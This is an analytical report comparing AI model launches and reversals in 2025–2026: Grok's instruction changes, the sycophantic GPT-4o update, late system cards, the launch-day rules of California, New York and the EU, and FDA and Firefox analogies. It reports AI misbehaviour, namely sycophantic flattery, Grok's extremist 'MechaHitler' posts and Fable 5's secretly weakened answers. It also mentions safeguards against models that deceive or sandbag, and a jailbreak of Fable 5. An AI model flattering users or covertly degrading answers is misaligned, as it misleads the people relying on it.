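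The New York Times later tested how much the instructions mattered by giving Grok system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asking it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder. When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, saying it lacked neutral statistics, but took a position under the 6 July prompt. xAI could have made a similar comparison before changing the prompt, although political survey questions might not have revealed how Grok would reply to extremists.

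xAI had already had trouble with an unreviewed instruction. In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture. He said the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that this showed the system was working.

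Publishing the prompt made that mistake easy to find and correct, but users can inspect only the instructions a company publishes, and only after they are in use. The July software change was outside the public prompt, so people discovered it through Grok's posts. After February, xAI had good reason to require a second person to approve such changes, whether or not it published them.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. xAI removed Grok 3's permission to be politically incorrect, but its next model, Grok 4, still had a similar one, according to The Decoder. On 15 July the company announced further changes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes found a meme from the previous week in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinions, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) highlighted a new instruction for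 Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

### The cases compared

The intervals below run from launch to the company's decision to reverse. For GPT-5 and Sora 2, users and rights holders waited longer for the change itself.

| Case | Launch date | Time to reversal | What the company reversed | Who noticed the problem | Warning before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | 24–25 April 2025 | 3 days after the rollout ended | The model's behaviour | Users, and staff monitoring the launch | Yes: some expert testers felt that something was off |
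| o4-mini update, OpenAI | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | Less than 7 days | The model's behaviour | OpenAI's automated monitoring | None disclosed |
| Grok instructions, xAI | 6–7 July 2025 | 16 hours after the software change | Instructions that shaped its replies | Users of X | Indirect: users had found another bad instruction in February |
| Removal of GPT-4o at the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 1 day | Loss of access, for paying users only | ChatGPT users | No specific warning known |
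| Sora 2 copyright rule, OpenAI | 30 September 2025 | 3 days | The opt-out rule for characters | Rights holders and users | Yes: staff had discussed the issue at length |

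## What happens when a model ships before its safety documents?

When a company launches a model before publishing its system card, customers have little more than the launch announcement to help them decide whether to adopt it, and outsiders have little more to help them decide whether to object. Google, OpenAI and xAI did this in 2025. They had signed voluntary pledges to report on their models, but the pledges were vague about timing. California has required publication by launch day since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice sets a similar deadline, but developers send their reports to a regulator, and the public may never see them.

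A late system card does more damage as release intervals shrink. OpenAI's median interval was 49 days in the first half of 2026, so a card published three weeks after launch would be unavailable for more than 40% of the time before the next major model. By then, a business may have rebuilt its software around the new model, and switching would be expensive if the card revealed a problem that would have stopped it from buying. Critics also lose their best chance to be heard. Readers found Fable 5's hidden limits quickly because Anthropic published the system card on launch day. The limits could have stayed secret for three weeks if the card had been that late.

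### The late cards of 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that its safety report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google still hadn't published it a week later. Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

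OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February but did not publish the system card until 25 February. On 14 April the company released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card and said it did not plan to write one. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and took about six weeks to publish a model card.

The companies' explanations varied in quality. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release. But in July 2023 it had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, and Nolan and Kahn judged that the promise almost certainly covered this model. The promise applied based on what a model could do and who could use it, so calling the release experimental was a poor excuse.

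OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. That reason fits the pledge better, since GPT-4.1 did not lead the field even when it was released. But OpenAI decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models, and customers who build on a less capable model still want to know how it behaves.

Google also said that it had done the testing but not yet published the results, which may well be true. An adviser to xAI similarly said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not check either claim without the documents. If executives relied on those tests to approve a launch, they presumably had a written account of the results, and even a short summary would have been more useful to customers than a promise.

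It is less clear that anyone broke a pledge. Nolan and Kahn call Google's delay an "apparent violation" and quote the White House pledge on what a report should contain, including tests for dangerous capabilities, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They quote no deadline from that pledge or from two later ones, a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. A company could therefore publish its report weeks after a model's release and claim to have kept its word, although the delay defeats much of the report's purpose.

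Google had a weaker case on another part of the Seoul commitments, its promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models' risks. Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kevin Bankston of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept falling short of their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to write binding requirements. California enacted such a law less than six months later.

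### What the law requires on launch day

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

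New York has largely copied these rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended RAISE Act, which has the same deadline and computing threshold, and almost the same list of contents.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on the market.

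| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | Published July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Report due | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market | Before or at deployment |
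| Delay allowed | None stated | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report | None stated |
| Who gets the report | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if necessary | The public |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

The 2025 explanations would be much weaker under SB 53. The law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be hard to defend for a flagship model open to the public. Finishing the tests without publishing the results would clearly not be enough. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would depend on how much computing went into training the model, not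 how it ranked against rivals. This is a firmer test, but outsiders can't apply it unless the company discloses the figure, and it could miss a very capable model trained with less computing.

The EU code is more lenient about the full report, which a signatory can deliver up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. That is three weeks, about as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company must still complete its full risk assessment before the launch. It must also submit an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

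Customers get less information under the European arrangement than under California's. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. But the European regulator sees far more than the public in California does, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

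Those details help only if someone has time to read them. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office was understaffed and constantly working to urgent deadlines. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

None of the three sets of rules gives the public time to respond before a launch. A developer can publish a 300-page system card at the moment it opens the model to customers and still comply fully. Same-day publication lets a cautious customer read the card before buying and lets critics object while the launch is still news, but critics cannot object beforehand to a release they have not heard about.

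The content requirements are also loose. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". The law requires summaries of a company's assessments but doesn't specify how thorough the summaries or the assessments should be. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

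### When does an update count as a new model?

Companies change their models far more often than they launch new ones. For example, OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o without changing its name. A duty that applies only to new models would miss most of these changes, so each set of rules also covers some updates.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. New York's act does the same. A company can therefore define "substantial" narrowly, and if it follows its own definition, a long series of small updates may never require a new report. SB 53 adds the computing used for later changes to the original total, but only to determine whether a model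 passes the 10²⁶ threshold. It does not require a company to assess the combined effect of small updates on the model's behaviour.

New York may end up stricter. The state is giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. If it required reports on specified kinds of update, developers would have less room to decide which updates to report.

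Under the EU code, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think a change undermines the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. This could happen because further training, new tools or more computing per answer has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The EU test is better than California's because it depends on risk and can apply even when the model's name stays the same, although the company still makes the first judgement.

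To catch gradual changes, the EU code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The exceptions are when the model hasn't changed, when it counts as similarly safe or safer, or when a more capable one is less than a month away. At the 2026 pace of releases, a company will often have replaced its best model within six months, so this requirement mostly matters for older models that remain among a company's best.

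One report may also cover several products. In the glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards can count as the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem to fit, since they differ only in their safeguards. Grouping them makes sense when the danger comes from shared abilities, but a customer needs to know about the particular version on sale.

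The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test of these rules. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. A flattering chatbot falls well outside that definition, so a framework written for SB 53 would probably not treat such an update as substantial. The EU code lists public mental health among the risks that companies should draw on when identifying systemic risks, which gives regulators a somewhat better basis for asking about such an update. But OpenAI had expected the effects to be subtle, so it would probably have decided that it didn't need a new report.

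### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose card came out on time. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported on launch day that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was treating it as High as a precaution.

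Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model at the High cyber threshold, and said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

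OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

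Even on OpenAI's reading, the launch depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI said indirect tests had shown this and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it harder to accept indirect tests as grounds for confidently ruling out long-range autonomy in the new model, though it doesn't prove that the model had crossed OpenAI's line.

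OpenAI had subpoenaed one of the critics, Encode, in connection with its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the other critic, the Midas Project, said his group had received a nearly identical subpoena, according to The Decoder. This history might make both groups less inclined to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but their complaint is based on published documents that anyone can compare.

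OpenAI may have always interpreted the rule the way it described in February, but it published that clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so nobody outside the company could challenge the interpretation before the launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity beforehand. Even a system card published on time comes too late if it changes how people should read a rule that the launch had to satisfy.

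SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework but does not specify who resolves an ambiguity in it. The law's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not mention the duty to comply. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI therefore had to publish a revised framework if its clarification counted as such a modification, but not if it merely explained the existing text.

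The 30-day allowance is odd because transparency reports are due at launch. A company appears to be able to change its framework, launch a model under the new version and publish that version up to 30 days later. Customers would have the transparency report at launch, but not the framework the model was released under. The EU code handles this better, since signatories must finalise their framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and send any update to the AI Office within five business days.

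California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which Nolan reported could reach millions of dollars. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Later in 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

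### Models at work before launch

A company can use a model in its own research long before any launch-day deadline applies. California's SB 53 does not count this as deployment, because no third party has access. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

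Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. They suggest that companies report what their models can do, which tasks the models perform, what safeguards apply and who has access. A company might, for example, state the share of changes to its training software that a human expert reviews. It would also report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

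Companies have reasons to resist disclosing such figures. The figures could reveal their research strategy, and Charnock and colleagues accept that news of a large shift toward internal use could push rivals to speed up. They therefore propose that companies publish only high-level summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders, which would be a modest burden. Without this disclosure, the public first learns about an internal model on launch day, when the model may already have helped to build its successor.

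### Is disclosure improving?

Developers may be publishing system cards more promptly. The complaints of early 2025 were about missing cards, but OpenAI and Anthropic published cards on launch day for GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5, whose launches led to two of the biggest disputes of 2026. Two launches are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic already supported publishing system cards at deployment and updating them after substantial modifications, according to its announcement on complying with SB 53.

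By contrast, broader measures of openness have fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

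The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also doesn't measure how many days pass between a launch and its system card, so a company could publish its system cards sooner and still score worse. The researchers published the 2025 results in December, a month before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether the law has made companies more open.

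## Was speed the cause of the failures?

Too little time before launch explains only a minority of the failures. Waiting two more weeks, or somewhat longer, with the same people and process would have fixed the late system cards, and it might have changed the hidden limits in Fable 5 and the copyright rule for Sora 2. It would probably have changed little else, because the companies mostly lacked a relevant check, overrode a warning or gave users no notice. Research on medicines suggests that rushing to meet a date is more dangerous than speed in general, although an economist at the American drug regulator and his co-authors dispute the finding.

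### Would two more weeks have helped?

More time alone would have fixed the late model cards. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so staff only had to finish the card. Two more weeks would not quite have been enough, since the late cards of 2025 took three to six weeks, but the companies needed no new test or rule to finish them. A fast schedule only partly explains the delays, though. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models more often than before and still published the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5 on launch day, so a company that treats the card as part of the launch can evidently finish it in time.

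Delaying a release doesn't make up for a missing check. If xAI had waited two weeks to make the software change that brought back Grok's old instructions, the change would still have brought them back unless someone at the company had happened to read the code in the meantime.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case, but I would class it as an overridden warning. With two more weeks, OpenAI's expert testers might have worked out what was bothering them, but the company already knew they were uneasy and preferred the favourable ratings from its A/B test. Running that test for longer would have produced more ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery. The testers' warning was easy to override because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to back it up.

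If a company doesn't tell people about a decision that affects them, delaying it only postpones their complaints. Had OpenAI launched GPT-5 two weeks later, the users who lost GPT-4o would still have protested. OpenAI might have found the fault in the automatic switch between models, which made the launch look worse, but fixing it would not have brought back the style that many users wanted from GPT-4o.

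Sora 2 is different because OpenAI had begun telling studios and talent agencies about its opt-out rule in the week before launch. Another two weeks would have given them time to object while OpenAI could still change the rule. OpenAI might have kept the rule anyway, since its staff had already discussed the issue at length.

The hidden limits in Fable 5 are the best evidence that speed caused a failure, because Anthropic gave speed as its reason. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that robust visible limits would have taken longer. Yet after researchers protested, it promised visible limits within the week, using the fallback it already had for cybersecurity and biology. Two more weeks would therefore probably have been enough to launch with visible limits, if Anthropic accepted more false positives. It is less certain that Anthropic would have used the time that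 way, because nobody outside the company had yet told it how damaging the secrecy would be. It could have asked a few researchers about this without delaying the launch.

False positives do decrease with time, though two weeks is too short to fix them. On the day after launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade. Anthropic fixed that example within days, but the wider problem took longer. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Some of that improvement may have depended on seeing real requests. If so, extra time before launch would have reduced false positives less than the same amount of time after it.

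The government shut down Fable 5 because of a dispute over how serious a jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within about two days of the launch, so they could presumably have found it earlier if Anthropic had given them the finished model. Anthropic could also have fixed it fairly quickly, since it had the new classifier ready 18 days after the shutdown order, a period that included difficult negotiations.

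But Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and had expected people to find others like it. With the same process, it would probably have launched anyway and had the same argument with officials. *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* (Jacobs) quotes the company's view that making any model jailbreak-proof is "probably impossible". Fixing this jailbreak would therefore not have ruled out a similar dispute over the next one.

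The 18 days don't seem to have brought the two sides closer on severity either. Alberto points out in *Fable is Back* that Anthropic used its relaunch post to repeat an argument it had already made to the government, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By the end of the 18 days, both sides could accept the new classifier, but they still did not agree on whether the original safeguards had been good enough.

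The table leaves out the withdrawn o4-mini update, because OpenAI disclosed too little about the fault to classify it.

| What went wrong | Cases | Would two more weeks have changed the outcome? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check covered the problem | Grok's instructions | No | Someone reviewing each change to the instructions |
| The company overrode a warning | Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Probably not | A sycophancy test, and more weight for testers' doubts |
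| People affected heard about a decision too late to object | Hidden limits in Fable 5; removal of GPT-4o; Sora 2's copyright rule | Possibly for Fable 5 and Sora 2; no for GPT-4o | Notice or consultation before launch |
| Staff finished a document late | System cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research and Grok 4 | Partly; the cards needed three to six weeks | More time, or a rule that the card must come out at launch |
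| A company and a government disagreed about a finding | Shutdown of Fable 5 | Probably not | An agreed severity scale, and someone to apply it |

### Two reversals in twenty launches

A list of failures can't show how often launches fail. By the count used earlier for release intervals, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made 20 major launches between 24 February 2025 and 9 June 2026. Two of them, GPT-5 and Fable 5, led to a reversal within days. The other 18 appear not to have, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was late and GPT-5.3-Codex led to a legal complaint.

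The remaining reversals don't belong in this count because the GPT-4o, o4-mini and Grok cases were changes to products already in use, and Sora 2 is a video generator. Companies make too many small updates for outsiders to count, so the failure rate for updates is unknown.

Reversals did not become noticeably more common per launch as releases sped up. One of the 11 launches in 2025 led to a reversal, and so did one of the nine in 2026, although the median time between OpenAI's releases had halved.

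The intervals before the two reversed launches show no pattern either. GPT-5 came 113 days after OpenAI's previous major launch, the company's longest gap in the period. Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8, Anthropic's shortest gap. Seventeen of the 20 launches have a known interval, since the other three are the starting points for each company. One of the five launches that came within 49 days of the previous one was reversed, as was one of the 12 that came after a longer gap. If the two reversals had fallen on the 17 launches at random, at least one would have landed among the five quickest about half the time. The sample is far too small to show whether speed matters.

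Faster releases would produce more frequent reversals even if each launch were no riskier. If one launch in ten is reversed, a company that launches every 98 days can expect a reversal about every 2.7 years, while a company that launches every 49 days can expect one about every 16 months. Customers and regulators have to deal with the total number of failures, so they may reasonably feel that things are getting worse even when the rate per launch stays the same.

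The count also includes only reversals that became public, which requires people to notice a problem and the company to respond openly. OpenAI accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers and took 25 days to correct the mistake, so the case doesn't count as a reversal within days. The mistake was arguably worse for users than the removal of GPT-4o, which OpenAI agreed to undo after one day.

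A quick reversal can also mean that monitoring worked, so the number of quick reversals reflects both how often companies make mistakes and how willing they are to correct them.

### Two months were not enough for Fable 5

Anthropic had already tried waiting much longer than two weeks. In April 2026, it decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because the model was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI. About two months later, it released Fable 5, which has the same hacking ability but stronger safeguards.

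Anthropic appears to have used that time well on the risk that worried it most. Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch produced no universal jailbreak. The company also had enough time to ask AI researchers what they would think of secretly weakened answers and to work out with the government what to do about a narrow jailbreak. It had done neither, and the launch went wrong over those two issues.

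This is an imperfect test of the value of time. The April model was an earlier version, so Anthropic gained two months of experience with this level of capability, but not two months of testing on the final snapshot. Its staff were also busy launching Opus 4.7 in the middle of April and Opus 4.8 at the end of May, each of which needed its own tests, approvals and system card. The people who had to think about Fable 5 may have had much less than two months to do so.

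### How a fast schedule could still be to blame

A slower schedule could have improved the release process itself, because staff build new tests between launches. Asking what would have happened "with the same process" therefore understates the case against speed. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time before April 2025, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. With longer gaps between releases, they would have had more chance to turn that work into tests the next model had to pass before launch.

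More time between releases doesn't guarantee that developers will use it to build missing tests. OpenAI had three months to build a test for emotional reliance after admitting it lacked one, but still launched its August 2025 model without it.

A fast schedule may also mean fewer people read each document carefully. At three minutes a page, reading Fable 5's 319-page system card takes about 16 hours. Anthropic had published another system card 12 days earlier, and many of the same people presumably worked on both.

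Anthropic left the hidden limits out of its launch announcement and misstated a risk rating in the card's summary. Tired or hurried readers easily miss such errors, but someone who compared the documents would have had a good chance of spotting both. Anthropic has not disclosed how many people reviewed the documents or how long they had, so it is plausible but unproven that the errors got through because reviewers were tired or rushed.

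Launch dates also become harder to move as they approach. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains why in a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A missed deadline is immediately visible and the penalty is fairly certain, while the damage from a worse decision is uncertain, hard to measure and may take years to appear. Officials therefore have a reason to meet the date even when they would like to know more.

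Executives at an AI company face a similar choice. Customers and investors notice a late launch, but they seldom hear about the doubt that might have justified it. When a vague worry arrives in the last few days, such as the testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off, executives have to weigh it against marketing plans, reserved computing power and a date that many people already know. Anthropic had told the US government several times when it planned to launch Fable 5. This doesn't prove that a date decided any particular case, but if dates do affect these decisions, we would expect late warnings to receive less weight than early ones, and problems to appear in whatever staff finish last.

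### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Researchers have tested a version of this prediction on medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency aims to decide on applications by a deadline. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the agency to meet the deadlines, but the fees provided about half of its budget for reviewing new drugs.

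Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn to find out whether the deadlines affected safety. According to Harvard Magazine, their data covered approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They checked whether the timing of approvals changed after Congress introduced the deadlines. They also compared what later happened to drugs approved shortly before a deadline and to other drugs from the same period.

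Their 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, against 3% of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American medicine label. The FDA objected that its data differed and that the deadlines were guidelines managers could miss.

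The FDA was right that the study contained errors. Carpenter admitted that it omitted "four or five" black box warnings, but said the agency's records had missed many too. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others.

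The correction reduced the relative risk from almost five times to three times but barely changed the gap between the groups' rates. However, the corrected rates amount to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

Carpenter and later co-authors extended the work to a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and used matching to compare drugs with similar characteristics. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Using records from the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the problems may arise in the last stage of a review. By then the FDA may have largely decided whether the drug works, but staff short of time may give too little attention to its label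 and to plans for managing its risks.

That explanation, if correct, fits the Fable 5 launch well. Anthropic had tested the model's dangerous abilities extensively, but it made mistakes in what it told users about a restriction. That information is roughly equivalent to a drug's label.

Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, disputed the findings in *Time Enough for Safety*, written with Schick and Lanthier. They argued that Carpenter's team had left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and had used data with clear errors. With cleaner data and additional variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

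Confounding is a serious possibility. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause problems later. Drugs approved at the deadline could therefore have more problems even if the deadline made none of them more dangerous.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) offers evidence that is harder to explain this way. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even where regulators have no formal quotas or incentives. Drugs approved during these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs should be ready just before a holiday. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials review applications less strictly when they are trying to finish pending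 work. An AI company might have the same problem with a launch date it set itself.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) separates haste at a deadline from speed in general. It followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest (ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.87).

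The medicines with short reviews may have been easy to assess, so the result doesn't show that hurrying makes medicines safer. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* also cites contrary work, which found more safety events among biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that were approved faster. Still, Downing and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with the view that every quick decision is careless. A reviewer who finishes early has stopped because the work is done, not because time ran out, as may happen on the last day.

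The evidence suggests that deadlines cause harm but doesn't prove it. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review, calls Carpenter and colleagues' finding a "potential link". That seems right based on the FDA's formal deadlines alone, but the study of holidays and month-ends makes me more inclined to believe the effect is real.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

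Software is a better comparison for frequent releases because companies can change a program after people have started using it. In 2011 Mozilla sped up releases of its Firefox web browser to about one every six weeks, which let researchers compare the same product before and after the change.

*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) summarises an early comparison that looked at crash rates, how long the browser typically ran before crashing, and the share of bugs that people found only after release. The rapid versions did not have significantly more bugs. Users ran into bugs sooner while using the browser, but developers fixed them faster.

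*Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid releases. Developers fixed issues faster after the switch but took longer to integrate the finished fixes into a release, so users did not necessarily get them sooner. The paper also reports that developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, sorted and fixed bugs faster after moving from yearly to quarterly releases.

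Firefox changed in other ways after 2011, and its developers were presumably gaining experience, so the schedule may not explain every difference these studies found. But the studies are evidence against the idea that releasing more often must make a product worse.

Surveys of software teams provide similar evidence. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks teams each year how often they release changes and how often those changes fail. It has generally found that the teams that release most often also report low failure rates, though in 2024 one group released less often than another and reported fewer failures. The overall pattern is only a correlation. A team with excellent automated tests can release every day because its changes rarely fail, and a worse team would not match its failure rate just by releasing as often.

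DORA's 2024 report also linked greater use of AI to less stable software. The researchers suspected that AI leads developers to release larger changes by helping them write more code at once. That fits the usual explanation that frequent releases can be safe because each one contains less that could go wrong.

### What carries over to AI models

The benefit of small changes should carry over, but only for companies that make them. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. Releasing them separately would have made it easier to see which one caused the problem. But more frequent launches aren't always smaller. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's average gain per major launch shrank as its releases sped up, while Anthropic's grew. The evidence from Firefox is therefore more reassuring about OpenAI's schedule than about Anthropic's.

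A company can quickly roll back a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the old version and controlled what users received. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot do this because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Firefox fixes were slow to reach users, and fixes to AI products can be delayed in a similar way. A company can announce a reversal within days but leave people waiting for the repair, as with Sora 2's copyright controls. Measuring the time to a reversal therefore makes correction look faster than it is.

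The research on deadlines probably applies here as well, with one important difference. FDA reviewers work to a date that someone else set, and the agency doesn't sell the drug. Executives at an AI company choose the launch date and can move it whenever they like, but they have a stronger reason not to delay because they earn money from the launch.

Software and AI differ most in how much harm a failure can do. A user can restart a crashed browser, and the next version can fix the bug, but if a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing it the next day doesn't undo the harm. A company can reasonably accept a steady rate of small failures in exchange for faster improvement, but not catastrophic ones. Even 20 launches without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, because if each launch had a one in a hundred chance of causing one, there would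 still be an 82% chance of seeing none.

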